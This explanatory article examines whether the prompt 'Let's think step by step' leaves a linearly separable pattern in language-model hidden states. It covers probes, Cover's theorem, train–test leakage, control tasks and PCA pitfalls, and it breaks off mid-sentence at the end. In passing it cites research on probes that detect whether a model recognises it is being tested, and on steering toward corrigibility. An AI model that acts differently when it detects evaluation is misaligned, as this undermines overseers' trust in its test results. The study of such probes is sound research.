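# Does "Let's think step by step" leave a distinct, linearly separable pattern in a language model's activations?

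## What does the phrase do, and what would a signature of it be?

"Let's think step by step" is an instruction that people add to a question for a language model, a program that writes text by predicting one small piece at a time. With the phrase added, the model often writes out intermediate reasoning before its final answer. Researchers call this written reasoning a chain of thought (CoT), and it tends to make answers to arithmetic and logic problems more accurate. As the model runs, it turns each piece of text into long lists of numbers, called hidden states or activations. Researchers have looked for a recognisable pattern that the phrase leaves in these numbers, and have tried to work out whether such a pattern is related to reasoning. They mostly study open-weight models, because anyone can download these and inspect the numbers.

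*Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners* (Kojima, Gu and colleagues, 2022), the paper that turned the phrase into a general method, shows its effect on a word problem. Megan gets 11 pieces of candy from neighbours and 5 from her older sister at Halloween, and the problem asks how long the candy will last if she eats 8 pieces a day. When the prompt called for an immediate answer, OpenAI's text-davinci-002, a version of GPT-3 tuned to follow instructions, wrote "3 days". With the phrase placed at the start of its answer, the same model added 11 and 5, split the 16 pieces into two days of 8, and answered 2.

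### Where the phrase comes from

Until then, the usual way to get a chain of thought was to put several worked examples in the prompt. Kojima and colleagues dropped the examples and ran the model twice. On the first run, they gave it the question, began its answer with the phrase, and let it continue. On the second, they fed back everything written so far, added closing words such as "Therefore, the answer (arabic numerals) is", and took the first number in the output. Their direct prompt put "The answer (arabic numerals) is" immediately after the question, which left the model no room to write out its reasoning first.

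On MultiArith, a set of 600 word problems that need several steps, accuracy rose from 17.7% to 78.7%. On GSM8K, a harder set of grade-school problems, it rose from 10.4% to 40.7%. Google's PaLM, with 540 billion parameters, gained about as much. Smaller models gained little or nothing. The phrase lowered text-davinci-002's accuracy by a few points on two easier sets, one of simple addition and subtraction and one of commonsense questions.

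The reported gain on StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions, is less solid than the gains on arithmetic. Accuracy rose from 12.7% to 54.8%, but random guessing would score about 50%, so the 12.7% suggests that the model often failed to output a usable yes or no. When Kojima and colleagues changed the closing formula to a plain "The answer is", accuracy was 54.3% with the direct prompt and 52.3% with the phrase. The same change barely affected the arithmetic gains.

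They also tried fifteen other sentences in place of the phrase, using the same model on MultiArith. Some encourage reasoning, some discourage or misdirect it, and some have nothing to do with it.

| Sentence at the start of the answer | Kind | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Let's think step by step. | instructive | 78.7 |
| First, | instructive | 77.3 |
| Let's think about this logically. | instructive | 74.5 |
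| Let's solve this problem by splitting it into steps. | instructive | 72.2 |
| Let's be realistic and think step by step. | instructive | 70.8 |
| Let's think like a detective step by step. | instructive | 70.3 |
| Let's think | instructive | 57.5 |
| Before we dive into the answer, | instructive | 55.7 |
| The answer is after the proof. | instructive | 45.7 |
| Don't think. Just feel. | misleading | 18.8 |
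| Let's think step by step but reach an incorrect answer. | misleading | 18.7 |
| Let's count the number of "a" in the question. | misleading | 16.7 |
| By using the fact that the earth is round, | misleading | 9.3 |
| By the way, I found a good restaurant nearby. | irrelevant | 17.5 |
| Abrakadabra! | irrelevant | 15.5 |
| It's a beautiful day. | irrelevant | 13.1 |
| (direct prompt) | none | 17.7 |

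"Abrakadabra!" and the remark about the weather leave accuracy below that of the direct prompt, so adding an arbitrary sentence does not produce the gain. The gain doesn't depend on the exact wording either, since "First," comes within 1.4 points of the full phrase, a difference of eight or nine problems out of 600. If a pattern in the hidden states marks reasoning, "First," should also produce it, and "Abrakadabra!" should not.

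The exception is the prompt that asks for steps and a wrong answer. It contains the whole phrase, and on Megan's problem the model wrote steps but made a mistake and answered 4. Accuracy was very low with this prompt even though the model still wrote out its reasoning, so accuracy doesn't reliably show whether a model reasoned in writing. A correct answer can be misleading too. After "Abrakadabra!" the model wrote that the candy would last 2.75 days, then answered 2, which was marked correct.

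### How much the phrase still helps

All of that dates from 2022. The strongest current models are mostly thinking models, which *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors* (2025) defines as models designed to generate long chains of reasoning before a final answer. Users no longer need a phrase to trigger this reasoning. According to *Exstill* (2026), OpenAI's reasoning models have an effort setting that ranges from none to max, Google's Gemini has a thinking level setting, and the strongest open models think by default.

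The reasoning itself still pays. In *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026), turning off the built-in thinking lowered GPT-5 from 98.8% to 95.5% and Claude Opus 4 from 97.9% to 95.4% on 1,037 questions from the American law school admission test. But this measures the effect of the switch, and the phrase is a different thing. Pushkin, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Guidance Starts to Outperform CoT Prompting as LLMs Improve*, measured the phrase itself on GSM8K, against a prompt that held only the problem:

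| Model | Problem only (%) | With the phrase (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 67.3 | 81.4 |
| Mathstral-7B | 83.8 | 86.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 88.6 | 90.9 |

Mathstral, which Mistral tuned for mathematics, usually writes its steps without any instruction, and the phrase adds only 2.3 points. Pushkin and colleagues expect that as models improve, they will do better with free-form answers than with the phrase, but in their own data, from three mid-sized models on one benchmark, the phrase helped every time. Worked examples have lost more of their value than the phrase has. With examples from the dataset, Mathstral scored 74.2% at best, almost ten points below its score when given only the problem, and *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (2025) likewise found that for strong models such examples mainly align the format of the output.

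The size of the gain also depends heavily on what counts as a direct prompt. In *Triggering Chain-of-Thought via Latent Feature Interventions in Large Language Models* (2026), He, Xiong and colleagues ran the same Llama model on the same benchmark and got 24.5% with direct prompting and 79.3% with step-by-step prompting. Their step-by-step figure is close to the 81.4% of Pushkin and colleagues, but the direct figures are more than 40 points apart. He, Xiong and colleagues' direct responses averaged 17 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word), which leaves hardly any room for working, whereas Pushkin and colleagues did not restrict what the model wrote.

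For models trained to think, the evidence on the phrase is thin and messy. In *Innate Reasoning is Not Enough*, Ge, Liu and colleagues (2025) added it for small models distilled from DeepSeek-R1, meaning models that learned to imitate a larger thinking model. On GSM8K, the 32-billion-parameter version rose from 82.7% to 92.0%, the 14-billion version slipped from 82.9% to 82.2%, and the 7-billion version rose from 35.7% to 69.6%. That last result is doubtful, because *The Zero-Step Thinking* (2025) reports 92.3% for the same 7-billion model with its thinking on and without the phrase. Ge and colleagues also report that, on another benchmark, many direct responses had fewer than 30 tokens of thinking. The phrase may have done little more than restore the thinking that their setup had failed to start. Among larger commercial models, Khan (2025), in *You Don't Need Prompt Engineering Anymore*,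 tested a model labelled GPT-5 on 1,317 GSM8K problems. It scored 96.36% with a simple step-by-step prompt and 94.00% with a longer one that added strict rules. Both prompts ask for steps, so the comparison cannot show what the phrase adds to a bare question.

Nearly all of these tests use mathematics, so they overstate how much the phrase helps in general. *To CoT or not to CoT?*, which combined a meta-analysis of more than 100 papers with new tests of 14 models, found that step-by-step prompting helps greatly mainly in mathematics and logic, and much less elsewhere.

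### Hidden states and the residual stream

A model first splits its text into tokens and gives each token a vector, an ordered list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B, a small open model for writing code, has 28 layers, and a token's hidden state at each layer is a vector of 1,536 numbers. In *Think Less, Code Better*, Ghoshal, Basak and colleagues (2026) searched the hidden states of this model and three others of similar size for traces of step-by-step prompts.

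Each layer works in two stages. Attention brings in information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward network then transforms each token's vector separately. Yang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *How Chain-of-Thought Works?*, write the vector that comes out of attention as $\tilde h$ and count which units of the feed-forward network it activates. In the standard design both stages add their output to the vector that came in. Leaving out some rescaling, layer $l$ computes

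$$\tilde h_l = h_{l-1} + \text{Attention}_l, \qquad h_l = \tilde h_l + W_{\text{down}}\,\text{Act}(W_{\text{up}}\,\tilde h_l),$$

where the $W$ are matrices fixed in training and Act is a simple nonlinear function. The running sum that each token carries up through the layers is the residual stream, and most studies of the phrase take their hidden states from it. At the top of the stack, the model converts the vector of the latest token into probabilities for the next one.

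In a causal language model, a token's hidden state depends only on that token and the ones before it. If the phrase comes after the question, the hidden states of the question's tokens are therefore the same with and without it, and any trace must appear in the states of the phrase or later tokens. The model computes the next token's probabilities from the latest hidden state, so if adding the phrase changes the probabilities for the first token of the answer, it must also change the hidden state they are computed from. That difference is a signature only if it recurs across questions and distinguishes prompts with the phrase from prompts without it.

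### Separability, probes and the difference in means

Let $A$ be the set of hidden states from step-by-step prompts and $B$ the set from direct prompts, all at the same layer. The sets are linearly separable if there is a vector $w$ and a number $b$ such that

$$w \cdot h + b > 0 \text{ for every } h \text{ in } A, \qquad w \cdot h + b < 0 \text{ for every } h \text{ in } B.$$

The boundary $w \cdot h + b = 0$ is a straight line in two dimensions and a flat plane in three. In 1,536 dimensions it is a hyperplane, which also divides the space into two sides.

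A linear probe is a classifier that looks for such a boundary. In the form that Ghoshal and colleagues use, it outputs a probability,

$$P(\text{step by step} \mid h) = \sigma(w \cdot h + b), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}},$$

and training adjusts $w$ and $b$ until the probabilities fit the labels. The score that counts is accuracy on questions the probe did not see in training, since vectors this long are often separable whatever labels they carry. A probe that gets 95% right has not shown strict separability, because some points lie on the wrong side, but it may still have found a signature worth having.

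The difference-in-means direction needs no training. For $n$ questions, each run under both prompts, it is

$$v = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} h_i^{\text{step}} - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} h_i^{\text{direct}}.$$

The mean difference $v$ may not separate the two prompts even when a linear probe does. Suppose hidden states had only two numbers, and two questions gave $(0,0)$ and $(4,4)$ under the direct prompt and $(1,0)$ and $(5,4)$ under the step-by-step prompt. Then $v = (1,0)$, because the phrase adds 1 to the first number of each state. Along $v$, the direct states are at 0 and 4 and the step-by-step states are at 1 and 5. No cut-off separates them, because the questions differ from each other far more than the prompts do. But the line $h_1 - h_2 = 0.5$ does separate them, and a study that checked only the overlap along $v$ would miss this.

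### Three claims

"The phrase leaves a separable pattern" can mean at least three things, and evidence for one is often poor evidence for the others.

It can mean that the prompts separate: given a hidden state, a probe can say which prompt the model received. Ghoshal and colleagues found this in all four of their small models. They put the comment "# Think step by step before implementing" in front of programming problems, and a probe told these prompts from direct ones with over 90% accuracy within the first few layers. In the basic version of Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B the comment raised the share of problems solved on one benchmark by 13.4 points. In the version tuned to follow instructions it lowered that share by 15.2 points. The prompts were just as easy to tell apart in both. (Ghoshal and colleagues trained this probe on all the problems and describe no held-out set for it, so the exact accuracy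 deserves some caution.)

It can also mean that the responses separate, so that hidden states differ between cases where the model reasons in writing and cases where it answers straight away. The label then comes from what the model wrote rather than from whether the prompt included the phrase. These two labels don't always match. Many current models write out steps when the prompt contains only the question. In *Are Large Language Models Aligned with People's Social Intuitions for Human-Robot Interactions?* (2024), GPT-4 was given the phrase but sometimes gave a score with no reasoning, or gave the score before the reasons. A probe that used prompt labels would count those responses as reasoning.

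The strongest version of the claim is that the difference in hidden states causes the model to reason. A probe cannot establish this, however accurate it is, because it only reads the hidden states. Researchers have to intervene, for instance by adding $v$ to the hidden states during a direct prompt (steering) and checking whether the model begins to write steps. He et al. doubt that $v$ is the right vector to add, because they think it mixes whatever triggers reasoning with formatting, wordiness and other by-products of the prompt.

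### Which token to read

Each token in a response has its own hidden states, so researchers must choose which ones to examine in each experiment. That choice largely determines which of the three claims the experiment can test.

At the last token of the prompt, the model has not yet written any reasoning, so a difference in activations there reflects how it processed the prompt and perhaps what it is about to do. But if one prompt ends in "step by step" and the other in a question mark, the final tokens differ, and a probe may detect little else. Chat models reduce this problem because their prompts usually end in the same fixed markers whatever the user typed.

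The first generated token is easy to confuse with the "first generation step", from which He and colleagues take their states. They define a state as depending on the prompt and the tokens generated before that step, so at the first step it depends only on the prompt. The state at the first generated token also depends on that token. On Megan's problem, the response to the direct prompt began with "3" and the response to the phrase began with "Megan", so a probe at that token could separate the two prompts by telling a number from a name, even if it detected nothing about reasoning.

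Averaging activations over the whole response includes the chain of thought and every other difference between a long explanation and a bare number. In the Llama experiment of He and colleagues, the average would cover 17 tokens in a typical direct response and 234 in a step-by-step one. They wanted to find features that trigger reasoning, and found both averages and maximum values consistently less effective for this than the first step. The average might well be better for telling reasoned responses from direct ones after the fact.

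By the last token of the response, the model has already written its answer and any working that led to it. A difference in activations at that point can show that reasoning leaves a trace, but it comes too late to have started the reasoning. It may also partly reflect whether the answer was right, since in Megan's case one response ended on 3 days and the other on 2.

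## When does it mean anything that two prompts can be separated?

The two prompts are certain to produce different activations, starting at the added phrase. When the phrase follows the question, the question's tokens have the same hidden states with and without it. A probe on those tokens must therefore score exactly 50%, because each vector appears twice with opposite labels and the probe can classify only one of the two correctly. This is a useful check on the code, since a higher score means the prompts differ before the phrase, perhaps by a stray token. *Decomposition-Induced Context-Memory Conflict* (2026) describes a similar error, in which software inserted the start-of-text token twice for a Mistral model. Correcting it changed the probe's result.

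The states can differ from the first changed token onwards. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proved that any two different prompts almost surely produce different states at the last token. The proof treats the squared distance between the two last-token states as a function of the model's weights. This function is smooth enough that it must be either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of weights that random initialisation has zero probability of hitting. It isn't zero everywhere, because some weights make the two states differ, and training by gradient descent does not move a model into that set. Deliberately coarse rounding of the numbers could still break the guarantee, but billions of comparisons on six real models found no two prompts with the same last-token state.

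Adding any phrase, or even a comma, changes the activations, so finding that "Let's think step by step" changes them doesn't show that its effect is distinct. It also doesn't show a consistent pattern, because the phrase could move the activations in a different direction for each question.

Even a difference that recurs perfectly can be trivial. Suppose every step-by-step prompt ends in a full stop, every direct prompt ends in "is", and someone reads the last token's vector before the first layer. Llama and Qwen models add no position information at that stage, so all the step-by-step prompts share one vector and all the direct prompts share another. A probe would separate them without error, even on new questions and even if the model's weights were random.

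### Cover's theorem

High accuracy on the probe's training data is even weaker evidence, because a flat boundary in thousands of dimensions can usually separate a few hundred points no matter how they are labeled. Cover (1965), in *Geometrical and Statistical Properties of Systems of Linear Inequalities*, calculated how many points it takes before this stops being true.

Take $N$ points in $d$ dimensions and give each of them one of two labels, which can happen in $2^N$ ways. Assume that the points are in general position, meaning that any $d$ or fewer of them are linearly independent. The number of labellings that a hyperplane through the origin can separate is

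$$C(N,d) = 2\sum_{k=0}^{d-1}\binom{N-1}{k}.$$

Orhan (2014), in *Cover's Function Counting Theorem (1965)*, derives this by adding one point at a time. Start from a separable labelling of the first $N$ points. If one of its separating hyperplanes passes through the new point, a tiny nudge puts the new point on either side, so the old labelling gives rise to two new ones. Otherwise it gives rise to one. Forcing a hyperplane through a given point uses up one dimension, so the labellings that double number $C(N,d-1)$, and

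$$C(N+1,d) = C(N,d) + C(N,d-1).$$

A single point can be labelled in two ways, both separable, and repeating the step from there gives the formula. Cover and Efron trace the geometric theorem behind the formula to Steiner, who proved it in two and three dimensions in 1826.

In two dimensions, the formula gives 6 separable labellings out of 8 for three points, and 8 out of 16 for four. Dividing the formula by $2^N$ gives the fraction of labellings that are separable, which equals the probability of getting at most $d-1$ heads in $N-1$ tosses of a fair coin. When $N$ is no larger than $d$, there are too few tosses to exceed that limit, so every labelling is separable. When $N = 2d$, there are $2d-1$ tosses, so by symmetry exactly half the labellings are separable. Cover called $2d$ the natural capacity of such a boundary.

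For hidden states of 4,096 numbers, the size in LLaMA-2-7B, the change from almost all to almost none is abrupt:

| Number of states | Share of labellings that are separable |
|---|---|
| 600 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 100% |
| 8,000 | about 98% |
| 8,192 | 50% |
| 8,400 | about 1% |

Running 300 questions both with and without the phrase gives 600 states. If we replace their real labels with coin tosses, a hyperplane can still separate heads from tails perfectly, because there are far fewer points than the 4,096 dimensions. On states it wasn't trained on, the same probe has an expected accuracy of 50%, because the coin tosses are unrelated to the prompts. With 120 held-out states, its accuracy would fall between about 41% and 59% in most runs.

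This is why it matters that Ghoshal and colleagues don't describe a held-out set for their coding experiment. Their smallest states have 1,536 numbers, so a linear boundary could fit any labels on up to 1,536 states in general position.

Real hidden states may lie close to a surface with far fewer dimensions, in which case fewer labellings are separable than the formula gives. A researcher can also reduce the number by compressing the states first. With 600 states compressed to 100 numbers each, fewer than one labelling in $10^{60}$ is separable, so a perfect fit would be strong evidence that the labels are not arbitrary, though it wouldn't show what they track.

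### Both versions of a question on the same side of the split

Held-out data help only if they are new. Each question gives two nearly alike states with opposite labels, and splitting them between the training and test sets can make the results badly wrong.

The four states used earlier to illustrate the difference in means show how. Two questions gave $(0,0)$ and $(4,4)$ with the direct prompt, and $(1,0)$ and $(5,4)$ with the phrase. Suppose a classifier is trained on $(0,0)$ as direct and $(5,4)$ as step by step, with the boundary halfway between them. It classifies $(1,0)$ as direct and $(4,4)$ as step by step, because each lies next to the training state with that label. Both classifications are wrong, even though a line can separate all four states correctly.

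*Decomposition-Induced Context-Memory Conflict* reports the same effect in real activations. Its data also come in pairs with opposite labels. When a random split separated the pairs, a probe at layer 8 scored 24.4% on the test set, far below chance. With the pairs kept together, it scored 56%, and the best layer reached about 88%. *Reading Human Preference from Looped Transformer Internal States* (2026) trained one probe to distinguish preferred replies from rejected ones. In that experiment, 74% of the test replies had their partner in the training data, and accuracy was 21.75%. A second probe in the same paper took the difference between two replies as its input. Its test set contained exact mirror images of training rows, and this leak raised its score to 84.5%.

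Splitting a pair between training and test data would tend to hide a real signature of the phrase, whereas splitting copies with the same label tends to create a
false one. This can happen when a study reads several tokens from one response or runs one question several times, because the near-duplicates can land on both sides of the split. *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses* (2026) traced a suspicious result to this cause. A control that should have been uninformative scored close to the maximum until all copies went into the same fold.

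The remedy is to put each question, with everything derived from it, entirely in either the training set or the test set. Grouping the data this way doesn't always change the result. In *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026), which probes for errors planted in reasoning, the grouped and ungrouped scores agree to within 0.003 on a scale from 0 to 1, and in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) they agree to within two percentage points. But grouping takes almost no extra work, and without it nobody can tell whether it would have changed the result.

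### Shuffled labels and control tasks

Given Cover's argument, one direct test of the whole procedure is to shuffle the training labels, retrain the probe and measure its accuracy on held-out data. *Knowing Before Answering* (2026) did this for 13 models on a three-class task. Accuracy fell to 33.2% on average, against 69% to 91% with the real labels. *To See or To Please* (2026) randomly labeled 1,000 hidden states from a single input condition, in three models that process images and text. Probe accuracy did not exceed 53% at any layer of any model, while probes for real differences in the input peaked at 99% or more.

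A shuffled-label score clearly above chance reveals a leak if the test covers every step that used the labels. Studies of the phrase often train one probe per layer and report the best. With dozens of layers, the best score will be partly luck, so the shuffled run has to include the search over layers. *Model validation in machine learning* (2026), a guide for biomedical research, recommends rerunning the entire pipeline inside each fold for this reason. It also warns against using test results to choose a model, which would rule out picking the layer by its test score.

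Passing this test shows that the labels correspond to something in the states, but not what that something is. *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode* (Sahoo, Jain and colleagues, 2026) reports 100% cross-validated accuracy and a highly significant shuffling test result for a difference that turned out to be in format.

A control task is a harder test, and people often confuse it with shuffling. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, studied probes that read a word's part of speech from ELMo, an early language model. For the control they gave each word in the vocabulary a random tag and kept that tag wherever the word occurred. The tags have no linguistic meaning, but words recur in the test data, so a probe can score well by memorising which word has which tag. They called the gap between the two accuracies selectivity:

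| Probe | Part of speech (%) | Control task (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |

The two probes are practically equal on the real task, but the more flexible one is almost as accurate on random tags, so its 97.3% is much weaker evidence about ELMo. The linear probe memorises less, which is one reason to prefer linear probes, but 71.2% on random tags is still a lot of memorising.

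*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of methods for studying models' internals, describes a control task only as random labels on the inputs. This leaves out the point of the design, which is that each word keeps the same random label, so a probe can memorise the labels and apply them to the test set. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that the control is a much simpler task than the one it is supposed to match, because under the control "love" is always a noun or always a verb.

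Experiments on prompts repeat the same instructions across many questions. As a control, one could give each of twenty instructions a random label and train a probe to recover the labels on new questions. The probe would probably succeed, because the same instructions appear in both the training and test data. A probe that separates "reasoning" instructions from others on new questions may therefore have memorised which instruction belongs to which group. To rule this out, some instructions, as well as some questions, have to be kept out of the training data and used for testing.

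### Other wordings, other datasets, and a sentence that asks for nothing

A classifier that sees only the text is a hard baseline for a probe to beat. *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026) includes a classifier built from short sequences of letters in the input, alongside its hidden-state probes. Such a classifier would perfectly separate prompts that contain "step by step" from prompts that don't. No probe can do better, so the interesting results come from prompts that a search for the phrase can't separate.

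"First," is one such prompt, since it raised accuracy almost as much as the full phrase and shares no words with it. If a probe trained on "Let's think step by step" also puts "First," on the reasoning side, the probe can't be relying on the words of the full phrase. *The Knowing-Saying Gap* ran a similar test on its planted errors. It trained a probe on four types of error, and the probe also detected a fifth type that wasn't in its training data.

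Testing a probe on new datasets checks for a different shortcut, in which the probe relies on features of one kind of question. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026) probed states from inside chains of thought, labeling each state by whether copying it into a direct prompt made the model answer correctly. They measured the chance that the probe ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, so 0.5 is guessing. For Llama 3.1 8B, the probe generalized only partly. The average was 0.84 on held-out questions from the same task, 0.71 on other tasks of the same reasoning type, and 0.65 on tasks of a different type.

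A pattern that transfers to new wordings of a prompt may not transfer as well to new datasets. *Decomposing how prompting steers behavior* (2026) fitted transformations that turn the hidden states from one prompt into those from another. These transformations held up well when the target prompt was reworded, but only partly carried over to other datasets.

Transfer can also fail almost completely. Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, trained a probe on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to tell test questions from ordinary user requests. It labelled 98.8% of the benchmark questions as tests and none of the requests. When a language model rewrote the requests in a benchmark's layout, the probe labelled 94.5% of them as tests. Length does not explain the error, because Devbunova had matched the two training sets for it. The error fell to 7.2% only after Devbunova retrained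 the probe on data in which layout and purpose varied independently.

Matching for length matters for the phrase as well, because the phrase adds several tokens to the question, and a probe could simply detect that something follows the question. The control is a sentence with the same number of tokens that doesn't ask for reasoning, such as a trimmed version of "It's a beautiful day." Questions followed by the control sentence will also be separable from bare questions. In *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) added either "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of prompts about film reviews. The activations of Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, grouped more prominently by the added word than by the review's sentiment, and simple clustering methods recovered the word instead of the sentiment.

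The test is therefore how a probe trained to separate the phrase from the bare question classifies the neutral sentence. If the probe groups it with the phrase, it has detected an added sentence. If it groups the neutral sentence with the bare question and "First," with the phrase, it may have detected a signature of the request to reason. If it groups both with the bare question, it has probably learned the wording. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) shows that such matching is practical, since it built its probe from 16 pairs of prompts alike in style, length and topic and tested it on four other datasets.

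### Separable and distinct

A distinct pattern should distinguish requests for reasoning, however they are worded, from other instructions as well as from no added instruction. Separability from a bare question isn't enough, because a request for bullet points is also separable from a bare question, and nobody would call that a signature of reasoning. A pattern might also be specific to requests for reasoning but too noisy to be strictly separable.

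*The System Prompt Illusion* (Usama and Chang, 2026) provides the widest evidence on how easily instructions separate. Usama and Chang placed 20 system prompts in front of 100 queries and sorted the prompts into five categories, such as personas, safety rules and output formats. In 14 models of up to 14 billion parameters, a linear probe identified the category with 97.8% accuracy on average, compared with 21% for guessing, and accuracy never fell below 85% at any layer. None of the prompts asked for step-by-step reasoning. If a probe can identify almost any category of instruction at almost any layer, we should expect it to identify "Let's think step by step" too, and its success wouldn't show that the phrase is distinctive. The probe may also have scored well partly by memorising the prompts. Usama and Chang describe ordinary five-fold cross-validation, and unless they held out whole prompts,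 the same sentences appeared in training and test data.

Usama and Chang also measured how much each prompt rearranges the states, using centered kernel alignment (CKA), which compares the pattern of similarities among a query's tokens under two prompts and equals 1 if the pattern is unchanged. They counted a layer as altered if its average CKA fell below 0.95. In the same 14 models, persona prompts altered 50.3% of layers on average, while safety prompts altered only 7.3%, close to the 4.9% for near-empty prompts like "You are an AI." So a probe can classify a prompt almost perfectly at layers where CKA stays close to 1. They conclude that the models register safety instructions without deeply acting on them.

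CKA can't fully support that conclusion, because it subtracts the average over tokens before comparing activations. If a prompt added the same vector to every token's state, this subtraction would remove it and CKA would stay at 1, whatever the vector's length. A difference-in-means direction captures exactly this kind of constant shift, which can change what a model writes. A signature is therefore still possible when CKA is close to 1, though a probe at 97.8% isn't enough to establish a distinct one.

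## What does a principal component plot show, and what can it hide?

Nobody can draw a vector of 4,096 numbers, so researchers who want to see whether two prompts separate usually reduce each hidden state to two numbers and draw those. A standard method is principal component analysis (PCA), which *Representation Learning* (2012) defines by the orthogonal directions of greatest variance in the data. Orthogonal means at right angles to each other. For "Let's think step by step", the procedure is as follows:

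1. Run every question under both prompts and save the hidden state at one layer and one token, such as the last token of the prompt.
2. Average all the saved states, from both prompts together, and subtract this mean $\bar h$ from each state.
3. Find the direction $u_1$ along which the centred states vary most. This is the first principal component, or PC1. Then find $u_2$, the direction of greatest variance at right angles to $u_1$.
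4. Give each state the coordinates $u_1 \cdot (h - \bar h)$ and $u_2 \cdot (h - \bar h)$, and draw a point there.
5. Colour each point by its prompt.

With $n$ states, the third step amounts to finding the eigenvectors of the covariance matrix

$$S = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(h_i-\bar h)(h_i-\bar h)^\top .$$

Each eigenvalue $\lambda_k$ is the variance along its component, so the plot shows a fraction $(\lambda_1+\lambda_2)/\sum_k \lambda_k$ of the total variance. This fraction is called the variance explained.

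PCA computes its directions from the states alone, and the prompt labels are added only at the end, to colour the points. The two colours therefore separate only if the choice of prompt is among the largest sources of variation in the states.

This protects the plot against the overfitting that Cover's theorem describes. A linear probe can separate 600 states of 4,096 numbers each, however they are labelled. On a flat plot of the same states, Cover's formula implies that a straight line can separate fewer than one in $10^{170}$ of the possible labellings. If a line separates the labels on the plot, they almost certainly correspond to a real difference between the states, though it could be a trivial one.

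If a straight line separates the colours on the plot, the plotted states are linearly separable in the full space. The line $a_1x + a_2y = c$ corresponds to a hyperplane with normal vector $w = a_1u_1 + a_2u_2$, which divides the states exactly as the line divides their points. But states can also be linearly separable when their colours are thoroughly mixed on the plot.

### A difference that the plot misses

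Suppose each hidden state had only three numbers. The first is 4 higher on average with the phrase than without it, and has a standard deviation of 0.5 in each case. The other two depend on the question's topic, have variances of 9 and 6, and are independent of each other and of whether the prompt includes the phrase.

With equal numbers of states from the two prompts, each group's mean lies 2 away from the overall mean. The variance along the prompt axis is therefore $2^2 + 0.5^2 = 4.25$.

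| Axis | Variance | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| Larger topic axis | 9 | 47% |
| Smaller topic axis | 6 | 31% |
| Prompt axis | 4.25 | 22% |

PCA selects the two topic axes, which together explain 78% of the variance. In the plot, the colours for the two prompts are completely mixed because both prompts ran on the same questions. But on the prompt axis, which the plot omits, a boundary halfway between the two means is four standard deviations from each. If the values on that axis are normally distributed, this boundary misclassifies about 3 states in 100,000.

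The prompt axis has more variance than the smaller topic axis only if the means are more than about 4.8 apart. Increasing the distance from 4.7 to 4.9 would change the plot from showing no sign of the prompt to showing two distinct bands, although a classifier would be almost perfect at both distances.

PCA can also miss a separation in real activations. *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods* (Im and Li, 2025) compared Llama-7B-Chat's hidden states for answers that showed a behaviour with those for answers that showed its opposite. For one behaviour, corrigibility (accepting correction from people), the two groups separated when projected onto the difference in means or a trained classifier's direction, but not when projected onto the directions that PCA found.

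In the three-number example, plotting the third component would reveal the prompt. But real states have thousands of components, and the one that separates the prompts may rank far below the first few. Since each question appears under both prompts, we can instead subtract the midpoint of its two states from each of them. This removes whatever the two states share, including the topic, and in the example it leaves only the prompt axis.

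### Clusters that reflect a full stop or one huge number

A plot can also show a perfect separation for an uninteresting reason. In the earlier example, every step-by-step prompt ends in a full stop and every direct prompt ends in "is". A plot of the last token's vectors before the first layer would therefore have just two dots, and PC1 would explain 100% of the variance, but the separation would reflect only the difference in final tokens.

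A very large coordinate can also dominate the plot, even if only one state has it. If we add a fourth number to the 600 states in the example above, and it is 0 in 599 of them and 300 in the other, its variance is about 150. PC1 now points along this fourth number and explains 89% of the total variance, so the plot shows one distant point and the other 599 bunched together.

Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, examined ten models from the GPT-2, Pythia, Qwen, Llama and Gemma families. In the middle layers, the first principal component accounted for between 70% and 99.9% of the variance. They attribute this to massive activations, which are unusually large values in a few coordinates at a few token positions. *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (2025) shows mathematically that one token with a large enough vector can make a single direction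 dominate, even when the other tokens' vectors don't line up with it.

How much massive activations distort a plot depends on the model and on which tokens are included. In Llama-3.1-8B they occur mainly at the first position, and leaving that position out reduced PC1's share of the variance from 97% to 3%. In Qwen-2.5-7B the share was still 99.7% without it. A plot of last-token states may therefore be fine for Llama and badly distorted for Qwen. If only one of the two prompts ends in a token with a massive activation, all of its states will lie far from the other prompt's, and the plot will show two tight clusters.

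High explained variance can therefore be a reason for caution. Delisle and Tan also trained sparse autoencoders, which are networks that rebuild a hidden state from a small number of learned directions. For Qwen-2.5-7B, the autoencoders accounted for 99.96% of the variance but missed 33.0% of the variance outside PC1. A two-dimensional plot of the same states could likewise explain over 99% of the variance and omit nearly everything that distinguishes one question or instruction from another.

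### PCA on differences between paired states

Zou, Phan and colleagues (2023), in *Representation Engineering*, apply PCA to differences between hidden states rather than to all the states pooled together. To study a function such as honesty, they run the same material under an experimental prompt that calls for the function and a reference prompt that doesn't. They subtract one hidden state from the other in each pair, run PCA on the differences, and call PC1 the reading vector. Between 5 and 128 pairs are typically enough. The subtraction cancels much of what the two states have in common, so topic should no longer dominate.

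But PCA normally begins by subtracting the mean, and the mean of these differences is the difference-in-means direction $v$, the very effect that the researcher wants to find. Suppose that four questions give the differences

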